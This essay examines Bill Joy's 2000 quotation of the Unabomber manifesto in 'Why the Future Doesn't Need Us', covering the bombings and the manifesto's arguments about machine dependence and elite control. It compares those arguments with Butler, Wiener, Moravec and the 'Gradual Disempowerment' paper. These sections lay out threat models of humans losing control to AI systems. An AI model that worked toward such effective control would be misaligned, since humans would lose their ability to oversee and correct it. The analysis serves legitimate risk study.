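# Bill Joy's quotation of the Unabomber manifesto in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

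## The bombings, the manifesto, Kurzweil's book and Joy's essay

In April 2000 the technology magazine Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in which Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies could drive humans extinct. Near the beginning he quoted three paragraphs, roughly 500 words, on what might become of people once machines could do everything better than they can. He told readers only afterwards that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who was then serving a life sentence for bombings that had killed three people. Joy had found the paragraphs in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the machines that Kaczynski feared.

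| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 25, 1978 | Kaczynski's first bomb injures a security officer at Northwestern University |
| June 24, 1993 | A mail bomb maims David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale |
| April 24, 1995 | The last bomb kills Gilbert Murray in Sacramento |
| September 19, 1995 | The Washington Post prints the manifesto |
| April 3, 1996 | Federal agents arrest Kaczynski in Montana |
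| January 22, 1998 | Kaczynski pleads guilty |
| Autumn 1998 | Kurzweil hands Joy part of his unpublished book |
| January 1999 | Viking publishes Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* |
| April 2000 | Wired publishes Joy's essay |

### The bombing campaign

Kaczynski was a mathematician who had taught at the University of California, Berkeley. He resigned, came to despise industrial society, and eventually settled in a small cabin that he and his brother had built near Lincoln, Montana. Someone found his first bomb, in a package, in a University of Illinois parking lot in Chicago. According to A&E's *The Unabomber Manifesto* (2025), the finder turned in the package, and it was returned to the Northwestern professor named in the return address. The professor did not recognize it and called campus security. It exploded when an officer opened it.

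Over the next 17 years Kaczynski mailed or planted increasingly sophisticated bombs. The early ones went to universities and airlines, so the FBI code-named the case UNABOM, which led to the nickname "Unabomber". According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), the task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff but learned little from the bomb fragments, because Kaczynski used scrap materials available almost anywhere. Studying the victims' lives also helped little. Investigators later learned that he had found his targets through library research and had no personal connection to them.

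The people Kaczynski injured included Percy Wood, the president of United Airlines; Janet Smith, a secretary at Vanderbilt University; Gary Wright, who worked at a Salt Lake City computer store and picked up a bomb in the parking lot behind it in 1987; and Charles Epstein, a geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, who lost part of an arm in 1993. The three people he killed were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento (December 1985); Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive in New Jersey (December 1994); and Murray, a timber industry lobbyist. None of the three was a scientist or had any part in building the intelligent machines that Kaczynski wrote about.

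Counts of the injured differ. Smithsonian Magazine gives 23, the usual figure, and the FBI gives 24. The Los Angeles Times' report on the guilty plea, *Families Find Justice in Plea by Unabomber*, gives 29. All three sources report three deaths.

David Gelernter, one of the wounded, was a friend of Joy's. He worked on parallel computing, which uses many processors to solve one problem, and his programming system, Linda, inspired parts of Jini, a networking technology that Joy helped to create at Sun. In the early 1990s Gelernter had also published *Mirror Worlds*, a book on how software would come to model the real world. The bomb he opened in June 1993 almost killed him. It permanently damaged his right eye and left him without the use of his right hand, an experience he described in *Drawing Life* (1997). Joy wrote that he, like many of his colleagues, felt he could easily have been the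 next target.

### The manifesto, the arrest and the plea

In June 1995 Kaczynski sent a text of about 35,000 words to The New York Times and The Washington Post under the signature "FC". He threatened to send another bomb, with intent to kill, unless one of the papers published it, and he offered to give up terrorism if they did. Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, recommended publication, partly in the hope that a reader would recognize the author. The Post ran the text on September 19 as an eight-page supplement outside its news sections, and the Times shared the cost. (People still disagree about whether the newspapers were right.)

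The text was *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), usually called the Unabomber manifesto. Kaczynski opened it by calling the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race. He argued that nobody could reform the industrial system in a way that preserved people's dignity and autonomy, and he called for a revolution, which "may or may not make use of violence", against the system's economic and technological basis. Little of the text is about computers. He devoted many pages to the psychology of what he called leftism and to a human need he named the "power process", which consists of having goals, making an effort, and attaining at least some of them.

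Joy later quoted paragraphs 172 to 174, from a chapter headed "The Future". Kaczynski offered this passage as one scenario among several. In paragraph 175 he supposed instead that computer scientists would fail to build artificial intelligence, and he found that future grim as well. He closed the chapter at paragraph 179, which Joy did not quote, by saying that it would be better to dump the whole system and take the consequences.

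Publication eventually worked as the investigators had hoped. Thousands of people sent in names. Kaczynski's younger brother David, a social worker in New York, and David's wife, Linda Patrik, noticed that the text closely resembled Theodore's letters, and in January 1996 David approached the FBI through a lawyer. He handed over letters and other documents, and the bureau's linguists concluded that the same person had almost certainly written them and the manifesto. Both the manifesto (paragraph 185) and the family letters contained the proverb "you can't eat your cake and have it too", which reverses the usual order of the verbs. Theodore had also grown up in Chicago, taught at Berkeley and lived in Salt Lake City, all areas that investigators had linked to the bombings.

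A judge issued a search warrant, and on April 3, 1996 agents arrested Kaczynski at the cabin. Inside they found bomb components, about 40,000 handwritten journal pages and one live bomb ready to mail.

Kaczynski never stood trial. His lawyers wanted to present evidence of mental illness. He told the court through counsel that he could not endure this, and he asked to represent himself. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kaczynski* (2001) describes what followed. A court-appointed psychiatrist found him competent. The judge refused his request to represent himself as a delaying tactic, and on the same day, January 22, 1998, Kaczynski pleaded guilty in exchange for the government dropping the death penalty. In May he received four consecutive life sentences plus 30 years. He then tried to have the plea thrown out as involuntary, and that appeal was still pending when Joy's essay appeared.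 Joy called the murders "criminally insane", but this was his own judgment, since no jury ruled on Kaczynski's sanity and competence to stand trial is a different question.

Shortly before Kaczynski's sentencing hearing, prosecutors released journal entries in which he wrote that his motive was "personal revenge" and disclaimed any philosophical justification. The Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences* reports that he told the court the government was discrediting him personally to discredit his views on technology. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the entries cast doubt on the picture he had promoted of the bombings as violence in the service of a theory.

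### How the passage reached Joy

Kurzweil was an inventor who had built the first reading machine for the blind, along with electronic synthesizers and early text-recognition software. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with dozens of patents. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he forecast that computers would overtake human intelligence and that people would merge with their machines and come close to immortality. He included Kaczynski's three paragraphs as a challenge to that forecast. Readers learned who had written them only after turning the page.

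Joy met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 at Telecosm, a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder, where both had given talks. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil maintained that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he took it more seriously from someone whose inventions he admired. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of his book, in which Joy found the manifesto passage.

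The passage went from a typescript sent under threat to a newspaper supplement, then to a book by Kurzweil, an enthusiast for intelligent machines, and then to a magazine that his peers read. Joy printed all three paragraphs in full, with only minor differences from the Post's version ("all the power" for "all power", for instance). The heading changed from "The Future" in the manifesto to "The New Luddite Challenge" in the version that Joy took from Kurzweil.

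Joy's readers had little reason to expect such an essay from him. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he had written vi, a text editor that programmers still used more than 20 years later, and assembled the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted the software that he never finished his doctorate. He then worked for Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, putting Berkeley Unix on the Internet, and joined the other founders of Sun in the early 1980s. There he helped design three microprocessor architectures and worked on the Java programming language. He had also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of research in information technology. Wired had featured his work on Jini less than two years before it published the essay.

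Joy had already taken up the subject at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, where he said that scientists could not simply do their work and ignore its ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon, if at all, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected computing power to stop doubling regularly around 2010. He now thought the growth could continue for another 30 years, which would make the computers of 2030 about a million times as powerful as those on sale when he wrote. That would be enough computing power for Kurzweil's robots to exist within readers' lifetimes, although Joy, who had spent his career trying to make software reliable, doubted that they would turn out as planned.

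### What Joy proposed

Joy's essay was about genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He argued that these three technologies differ from the weapons of the twentieth century in two ways. First, their products can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a microscopic robot could multiply and spread the harm beyond where an accident or attack began. Second, they need no rare materials or large facilities. Building a nuclear weapon required a state, or something like one, but with these technologies knowledge alone might let a small group or a single person cause destruction on a massive scale. He coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for this. Companies were developing all three for profit, with nobody in charge overall, and he thought the last chance to assert control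 was approaching fast. He concluded that people should give up some of the work altogether.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This was radical because it would stop some of the research itself, not only ban finished weapons. He rejected leaving Earth as an alternative because it would abandon most of humanity and the dangers might follow the emigrants. He also rejected defensive shields, which could not be ready in time and which he judged would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against.

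Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had stopped developing them unilaterally and without preconditions, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then prohibited them. He admitted that his own case was harder, because genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. Checking compliance would therefore mean inspecting private companies on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues where necessary. He argued that some lines of research should end but never specified which ones.

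Relinquishment is therefore selective, an approach Kaczynski had rejected. In paragraph 200 of the manifesto he argued that modern technology is one tightly organized system, so anyone who keeps some of it ends up keeping most of it. The only goal he would accept was destroying all of it. Joy, by contrast, believed that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably.

The word "Luddite" blurs that difference. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke knitting frames and power looms in the 1810s in a fight over wages and control of their trade. Today the word is mostly an insult for anyone who opposes a technology or is slow to adopt it. Joy called Kaczynski "clearly a Luddite" but rejected the label for himself and for his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had written an editorial about the hazards of genetically engineered crops around the time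 a New York Times headline promised vitamin-enriched rice "unless the Luddites win". He did not define the term, but his defense of the Lovinses suggests where he would have drawn the line: he believed that they, like him, would probably welcome the rice if its developers took proper care.

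## What the quoted passage argues

The passage contains two arguments with the same starting point. In the dependence argument, people lose control to machines because they come to rely on them. In the elite-control argument, a small group of people keeps control of the machines, and nobody needs the work of the rest. Kaczynski gave no evidence for either argument in the passage, so each is only as sound as its premises.

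### The premises

Both arguments, in the version Joy printed, begin the same way:

1. Computer scientists build machines that "can do all things better than human beings can do them".
2. Vast, organized systems of these machines do all the work, and no human effort is necessary.
3. People either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control over them.

If people let the machines decide, the dependence argument continues:

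4. As society grows more complex and the machines more intelligent, people hand over more decisions, because the machines' decisions "will bring better results than man-made ones".
5. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
6. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
7. The machines are therefore in effective control.

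If people keep control, the elite-control argument continues:

8. The average person may control a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite controls the large systems, as Kaczynski thought it already did.
9. Better techniques give the elite more power over everyone else.
10. Everyone else is "superfluous, a useless burden on the system", because the elite no longer needs their work.
11. The elite exterminates them, or lowers the birth rate until they die out, or looks after them in the role of "good shepherds".
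12. Under the good shepherds people have physical comfort, a hobby, and "treatment" if they are dissatisfied. Their lives have no purpose, so the elite has to engineer them until they stop missing it. They may be happy, but they are not free.

In the dependence argument, Kaczynski concluded only that the fate of the human race would be at the mercy of the machines. He wrote that nobody could guess how they would behave, and he did not predict that they would harm anyone. He also said he was not suggesting that people would hand over power on purpose or that the machines would seize it.

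### What Kaczynski wrote around it

*Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2010) reprints the manifesto with corrected spelling and punctuation. Joy's text differs from that edition in a few more small ways. Kaczynski writes that people let machines make "more and more of their decisions", while Joy's text has "more of their decisions". Joy's text also has "conjectures" instead of "conjecture", and two words change places in the sentence about freedom. None of these differences alters a premise, though the missing "and more" slightly weakens the suggestion of a steady drift.

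Joy's extract opens with "First let us postulate" but omits the second supposition, that artificial intelligence fails. In that case, Kaczynski expected a growing surplus of less able workers, while employers demanded ever more training and docility from the rest, until they resembled "cells of a giant organism". Joy also left out paragraphs 176 and 177. In paragraph 176, Kaczynski considered mixtures of his scenarios. Machines might do the important work while people shined each other's shoes and drove each other around in taxicabs, which he thought a contemptible way for the human race to end up. In paragraph 177, he conceded that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities".

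Joy also did not quote the plan that followed. Kaczynski wanted revolutionaries to promote stress and instability in industrial society, and to make sure it could not recover once it broke down: "The factories should be destroyed, technical books burned, etc." He acknowledged in paragraph 167 that if the breakdown were sudden, many people would die, because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology. He wanted the attack to take place in all nations at once and accepted the risk that dictators might end up dominant.

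He then spent paragraphs 213 to 230 on leftism, arguing that the movement must refuse to work with leftists because they would embrace technology as soon as they controlled it. The only trace of this in the passage is the description of the good shepherds as "soft-hearted liberals".

The quoted passage is a conditional forecast and contains no recommendation. Someone can accept all its premises without accepting the manifesto's call for revolution, which depends on further claims, including that no society can keep some modern technology and give up the rest.

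### The "power process"

The claim that comfortable people would have purposeless lives rests on the "power process", the need to reach goals by effort, which Joy's quotation doesn't explain. In paragraphs 33 to 44, Kaczynski wrote that this need probably has a biological basis and usually includes autonomy, meaning that people direct the effort themselves, alone or in a small group. He allowed that some people may not need autonomy. His example was a man who can have anything he wants by wishing for it. The man has a lot of fun at first, then becomes bored and demoralized, and may end up clinically depressed. People whose every physical need the good shepherds satisfy are in nearly the same position.

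The "wholesome hobby" in the passage is an example of what Kaczynski called a "surrogate activity", the pursuit of an artificial goal that people set themselves merely to have something to work toward. He counted most science, athletics, art and career-building as surrogate activities, and thought most people found these less satisfying than real goals.

Kaczynski's support for the claim that surrogate goals satisfy less is thin. He admitted that Emperor Hirohito, who had no need to work for anything, distinguished himself in marine biology. He pointed out that money-makers, scientists and long-distance runners are never at rest, but people may also keep going because they find the activity worthwhile. To identify a surrogate activity, he asked whether a person busy securing food and shelter in a varied and interesting way would feel deprived without it. A hunter who never learned mathematics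 will not miss it, but that is little evidence of whether mathematics satisfies a mathematician.

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen concluded in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) that Kaczynski's arguments rely on several highly implausible philosophical premises. In the quoted passage, however, only the outcome in which the elite acts as good shepherds relies on the theory of the power process. The argument about dependence on machines does not rely on it, and neither do the outcomes in which the elite gets rid of everyone else.

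### Whether the two cases cover everything

Kaczynski supposed that either the machines make all their own decisions or people control them, but many arrangements lie in between. People might set the goals and keep a veto while relying on machines for advice. They might let machines run shipping but not the courts, or let many owners run competing systems. His paragraph on mixtures does not cover these cases, because its example is about who does the work and leaves open who makes the decisions.

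This gap is a particular problem for the elite-control argument. If the decisions that keep society running become too complex for human beings, they also become too complex for the elite, who would then depend on the machines like everyone else. The elite can stay in charge only if the machines remain obedient and simple enough to supervise. Kaczynski seems to have partly recognized this. He wrote in paragraph 163 that only a few people would have real power, and that even they would probably have "very limited freedom" because the system would regulate their behavior too. An elite in that position could hardly choose freely among extermination, managed decline and benevolence.

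Kaczynski also gave no reason why control must go to a tiny group, beyond the phrase "just as it is today". Governments can break up companies, tax their owners or run large systems themselves. They may fail to do so, but that is a political claim he needed to argue for.

According to Pessimists Archive's *The Unabomber was an AI doomer obviously*, over-regulating AI "would almost certainly increase that risk", meaning the risk that an elite few control powerful AI. This is plausible for rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, but less so for rules that apply only to the largest systems. It is also an objection to one remedy and does not challenge the premises of the elite-control argument.

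### Better results by whose measure

Kaczynski argues that people will delegate decisions to machines because the machines' decisions bring better results. Whether they do is easy to check for a weather forecast or a delivery route, but much harder for a prison sentence or a school curriculum, where people disagree about what counts as a good result. A society could in principle delegate the means and keep arguing about the ends, in which case delegation would stop well short of covering all decisions.

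But "better" usually means better for whoever adopts the machine. A bank that replaces its loan officers with software may earn more while its borrowers get worse treatment, and the bank makes the decision. This undermines the picture of a whole population choosing machine decisions because it prefers them. It also strengthens the prediction that decisions will be handed to machines, since that can happen even where most people would be better off without it.

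In paragraph 156, which Joy did not quote, Kaczynski described how people can be pressured to adopt a technology even if not everyone approves of it. He imagined a treatment that greatly reduces psychological stress and has no side effects. If many people take it, the general level of stress falls, so the system can impose more stress, and eventually few people can cope without the treatment, even though it was never compulsory. This is a better account of why people would accept more and more machine decisions than the one in the quoted passage, because it explains why those who object would go along.

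### Whether people could turn the machines off

An electricity grid makes a good test, because operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. If they fail, the grid's frequency drifts away from its set value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) and equipment disconnects to protect itself. Much of the balancing is already automatic. Suppose a regional operator delegated the rest as follows:

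1. Software forecasts demand, and staff decide which power plants to run.
2. Software proposes a schedule every five minutes, or 288 a day. Staff check each one and rarely find a reason to refuse.
3. Staff let the schedules through by default and step in only when an alarm sounds.
4. Households connect millions of batteries, solar panels and car chargers. Software sends them instructions every four seconds, or 21,600 times a day, and nobody can check these.
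5. The software balances the grid so precisely that the company closes the spare plants it kept for emergencies. It also stops training people to balance the grid by hand.

While staff were still checking schedules, they could have switched the software off and gone back to the old method the same afternoon, at some cost. Once the spare plants and the trained staff are gone, switching it off would black out hospitals and water pumps. Every step was cheaper or more reliable than what came before, and nobody ever decided to give up control. So the mechanism Kaczynski described is coherent, and software only has to be better than people at one job, not every job, to make them dependent on it for that job.

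Kaczynski argued in paragraph 159 that a long series of small advances would prevent rational and effective public resistance. Joy saw the same pattern in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and great danger. Others found the gradual pace reassuring. When Joy described Kurzweil's forecast of humans merging with robots to Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel supercomputers, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

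The grid example also shows what the argument leaves out. The company became unable to do without the software when it closed the plants and stopped the training. Those are ordinary business decisions, and a regulator could forbid them or require spare capacity and regular drills without the software. The company could also replace the program with another one instead of obeying it or turning everything off. And "suicide" overstates the likely result of turning off a single system. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and the operators did not realize that lines were failing. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but engineers restored most of the supply within days.

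Losing many systems at once would be far worse, since engineers repairing the grid need telephones, fuel and food. Spare plants and drills also cost money every year, and they look wasteful while nothing goes wrong. The premise that people could not switch the machines off therefore depends on whether governments will keep paying for these preparations, and a company or country that pays will face competitors that don't.

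Kaczynski thought dependence on machines could be reversed. He argued in paragraphs 207 to 210 that technology which relies on large organizations regresses when those organizations collapse, as Roman aqueducts did after the empire fell. He valued freedom and dignity above a long life and thought a collapse would do more damage the longer the system grew, so he concluded that people should bring the system down early.

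### Earlier versions of the dependence argument

Kaczynski was not the first to argue this way and did not claim to be. In his 2010 foreword, he named writers who had held that no society controls the long-term effects of its technology, including the French thinker Jacques Ellul, the Mexican thinker Samuel Ramos and, as a forerunner, Samuel Butler.

Butler was an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand when he published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He argued, with some irony, that machines were evolving faster than animals and that people already spent their lives tending them. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and might be better off for it. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Butler thus made the dependence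 argument, including the premise that people cannot switch the machines off, 132 years before the manifesto. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar reasons that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their machines, even knives and clothing, and the knowledge of how to make them.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the argument a more technical form. In a 1960 article in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he warned that machines may act so fast that people understand what is happening too late to intervene, so people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. His argument requires only that machines act faster than people can judge, not that they surpass people at everything. He had also stated a form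 of the elite-control argument ten years earlier, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that such machines were helpless by themselves, but that the danger was that some people would use them to control the rest.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the "good shepherds" idea, one without intelligent machines, from the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville. In the nineteenth century, he imagined a mild, provident government that resembles a parent, except that it wants its subjects to stay in "perpetual childhood".

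The writer closest to Kaczynski in time was Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Joy quoted his book *Robot* alongside the manifesto. Moravec expected robotic industries to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford the necessities of life. This could happen through prices alone, without anyone delegating decisions to machines. He added that governments could prevent it, at least for a while, by taxing the robot industries and supporting people on the proceeds.

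### "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest recent version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argued that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. They did not cite Kaczynski, Joy, Butler or Wiener. The forerunners they listed were mostly recent, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about slow forms of existential catastrophe in 2002, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure" at the expense of what they care about.

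The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. As AI replaces human work, both forms of influence weaken, and the losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect human jobs.

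Kulveit and colleagues differ from Kaczynski mainly on why people delegate. Kaczynski thought people would do so because the machines made better decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argued that competition pushes them to, since a company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, and the same holds among states. A person can therefore see the danger clearly and still be unable to avoid it alone. Kulveit and colleagues also expected an outcome between Kaczynski's two cases, in which human authority survives in name but politicians ask AI systems what to legislate, how to draft the law, and what the existing law means.

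*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes an earlier taxonomy by Bales, which distinguishes AI systems that actively exercise power over people, systems that undermine people's ability to get what they want, and systems that play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Kaczynski's dependence argument, like *Gradual Disempowerment*, does not require AI to actively exercise power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, connects the scenario to individual users. If people working with AI produce work that departs from their own values but still outcompete people working alone, more of the important work will depart from human values, even though a person took part in all of it.

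### Whether political rights depend on useful work

Kaczynski asserted in half a sentence that the elite would have no reason to keep the masses once it no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues supplied a mechanism, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly. States needed their citizens' labor, taxes and military service, and this pushed them to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, whose governments live off oil and need little from their citizens, tend to be less responsive to them.

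The oil states are weaker evidence than they may appear. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their governments provide generous services but allow few political rights, so they resemble the good shepherds more than the exterminators. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The pattern suggests that revenue that doesn't come from taxpayers helps rulers who already face weak opposition, and that institutions built beforehand can withstand its effects.

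Retired and severely disabled people also keep the vote and public support without doing paid work. But they live among workers who are their relatives and expect to be old one day. No state has existed in which almost nobody's work mattered, so there is no historical example to settle the question.

Control of force may matter more than whether citizens are useful. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that machines could replace them. This supports Kaczynski's premise that better techniques will strengthen the elite, even if citizens remain useful, but it doesn't give the elite a motive for murder. Supporting everyone becomes cheaper as machines produce more, so people would be less of a "burden" in the world he described than in his own. The elite would have to be ruthless to exterminate people, but people could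 lose their say even if the elite were only indifferent to them.

### Criticism of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Some critics doubt that people would lose control of the economy at all. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, calls the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated". People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and superhuman AI could invest it for them. Kulveit and colleagues had already cited the case of England's landed aristocrats, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Even if the objection is right, it applies only to owners of capital, who would be a small fraction of humanity. Everyone else would depend on them or on a government that taxes them, which is close to the elite-control argument. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar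 point about solutions like Moravec's, arguing that a government that hands out the wealth from AI gains leverage over people who no longer fund it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticized the scenario on sociological grounds. He argued that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main cause of social change, describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and show society sliding toward catastrophe with little opposition. He thought this unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites in 1811 and 1812 to the English farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He also noted that strikes over AI had already begun in creative industries, and that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize.

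This complaint about emphasis is fair, and it applies more strongly to Kaczynski, whose passage gives the public no role except to delegate. But the examples show that people resist, not that they win. Jedlička himself conceded that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues did discuss resistance, arguing that states equipped with AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect. Whether they are right depends on whether states acquire such systems before people organize, and neither side offered an estimate.

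Jedlička's other main objection is that countries will diverge. He expected the European Union, with its tradition of market regulation and workers' rights, to absorb job losses better than the United States, and China to keep tighter control over deployment, so a "global and permanent" loss of human influence seemed unlikely to him. Kulveit and colleagues had considered a world in which some countries hold back. They worried that those countries would give up the economic benefits of AI, leaving the most powerful economies to the states whose people had the least influence.

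## Why Joy quoted the passage and named its author last

Joy found these three paragraphs the most troubling part of Kurzweil's preprint. Immediately after quoting them, he wrote that he was "no apologist for Kaczynski", but that calling the man a Luddite was not enough to dismiss his argument. He "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and "felt compelled to confront it".

Joy endorsed only some of the reasoning in three paragraphs of the manifesto. He never said which part, though a reader could easily accept what Kaczynski wrote about dependence on machines and reject what he wrote about an elite.

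Feral House, which published Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, later reprinted Joy's remarks without the limits he had placed on them. It described him as a "technophile" who had expressed his regard for Kaczynski's writing, and it replaced "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]". It also cut the sentence in which Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, with no ellipsis to mark the cut.

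### Trying it out on friends

Before he wrote the essay, Joy tested the passage on friends by handing them Kurzweil's book, letting them read the quotation, and watching them discover who had written it. He did not say how they reacted. He reported an answer from only one friend, Hillis, who was responding to Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots.

Joy also showed his friends material from Moravec's *Robot*, which he found "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". This was sensible, because a friend who recoiled from the Unabomber's name could not dismiss Moravec so easily. Moravec had founded a leading robotics program and expected robots to succeed humans eventually.

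In *Oral History of Bill Joy*, Bochannek (2011) asked Joy what had inspired the essay. Joy recalled a lot of utopianism in 2000. He said people had written about the dangers of technology in the 1950s, but "the conversation had gone cold". He worked out the story while involved with the Aspen Institute's Global Poverty Initiative and took it to Wired's editor, who agreed to help because it "needed to be told in a certain way". He did not say whether she helped decide to withhold Kaczynski's name.

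In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) interviewed Joy for Wired after Joy left Sun. Joy said that the essay's title was the magazine's and that the essay would have been less "striking" if he had proposed a set of solutions. He might have held back the name of the passage's author for the same reason, but he never said so. He said his aim was a much larger discussion. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported in October 2000 that Joy had been giving talks or writing follow-up articles at least once a week.

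Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written. His one complaint was that web readers could not easily tell his words from those he was quoting, "the Unabomber, for instance". He called this the fate of the engineer, "hoist by my own device". A magazine can set off a quotation with type and indentation, which often disappear when text goes online. Naming the author last made the problem worse, because readers did not learn who had written the passage until after they had read it.

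### What Kurzweil did with the same paragraphs

Kurzweil printed the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to answer it. He granted that Kaczynski had made a compelling case about the damage that came with industrialization, but he objected to the proposal that all of humanity give up its technology. He thought this was neither attractive nor possible, since there were too many people and too little nature left to return to. He concluded that, for better or worse, people were stuck with technology.

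That is a good reply to the manifesto, but it barely answers the passage, which recommends nothing. Someone who says humanity is stuck with technology has conceded much of the prediction about dependence.

Kurzweil's answer to the prediction itself has to come from the rest of his book. If people merge with their machines, there is no separate group of humans to lose control. But people who refuse to merge or cannot afford it would be in much the same position as the masses in Kaczynski's second scenario, with the enhanced humans as the elite.

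Kurzweil also doubted that anyone could stop computer technology. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, that halting it, "or any fruitful technology", would mean repealing the realities of economic competition and the quest for knowledge. "It's not going to happen," he said. Joy took Kaczynski's passage from a book by Kurzweil and used it to introduce selective relinquishment, a policy that Kaczynski had rejected and Kurzweil did not expect anyone to follow.

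### What late naming can test

Delayed attribution lets readers judge a text before they learn who wrote it. Joy's readers learned the author's name sooner than Kurzweil's did. A footnote number at the end of the passage pointed to a note about the manifesto, and Joy named Kaczynski in the next sentence.

Naming the author last lets a reader check whether his opinion of the passage depends on who wrote it. Suppose he finds the three paragraphs reasonable, then finds them unreasonable after learning that Kaczynski wrote them. He has learned nothing new about machines, elites or electricity supplies, so if he cannot point to a premise he now doubts, his second opinion is about Kaczynski. He could not make this check if he had known the author's name from the start.

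Kurzweil and Joy both presented the passage inside the work of an eminent technologist, and Joy introduced it as coming from Kurzweil's book, so readers would naturally assume Kurzweil had written it. They may have been more generous to a scenario they thought came from a famous inventor than to one in an unsigned pamphlet. Some readers already knew who had written it, because the Washington Post had printed the whole manifesto less than five years earlier.

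The larger limit is that Kurzweil chose the excerpt. The passage is about 1.4 percent of the manifesto and does not call for any action. Had he chosen the opening, where Kaczynski describes the Industrial Revolution as a disaster, or the pages on the psychology of leftists, or the advice to burn technical books, readers would have reacted differently and many would have guessed the author. A reader who agrees with the excerpt learns only that Kaczynski could write three plausible paragraphs. Joy, who wrote of "this single passage", did not claim that this made the whole manifesto plausible.

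A reader's agreement is also weak evidence that a forecast is true. A forecast can seem reasonable because it is well written, or because it omits possibilities that would undermine it, as Kaczynski's does. Hiding the author's name removes one source of error but does not correct these.

### Experiments with a changed name

Psychologists had studied this effect long before Joy's dinners with friends. Lorge and Curtiss, in *Prestige, Suggestion, and Attitudes* (1936), asked people how much they agreed with political quotations and how much they respected the public figures who might have said them. Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing" appeared under his own name and under Lenin's. Agreement tended to follow respect for the supposed author. The usual interpretation was that prestige changes people's opinion of a statement while the statement itself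 stays the same.

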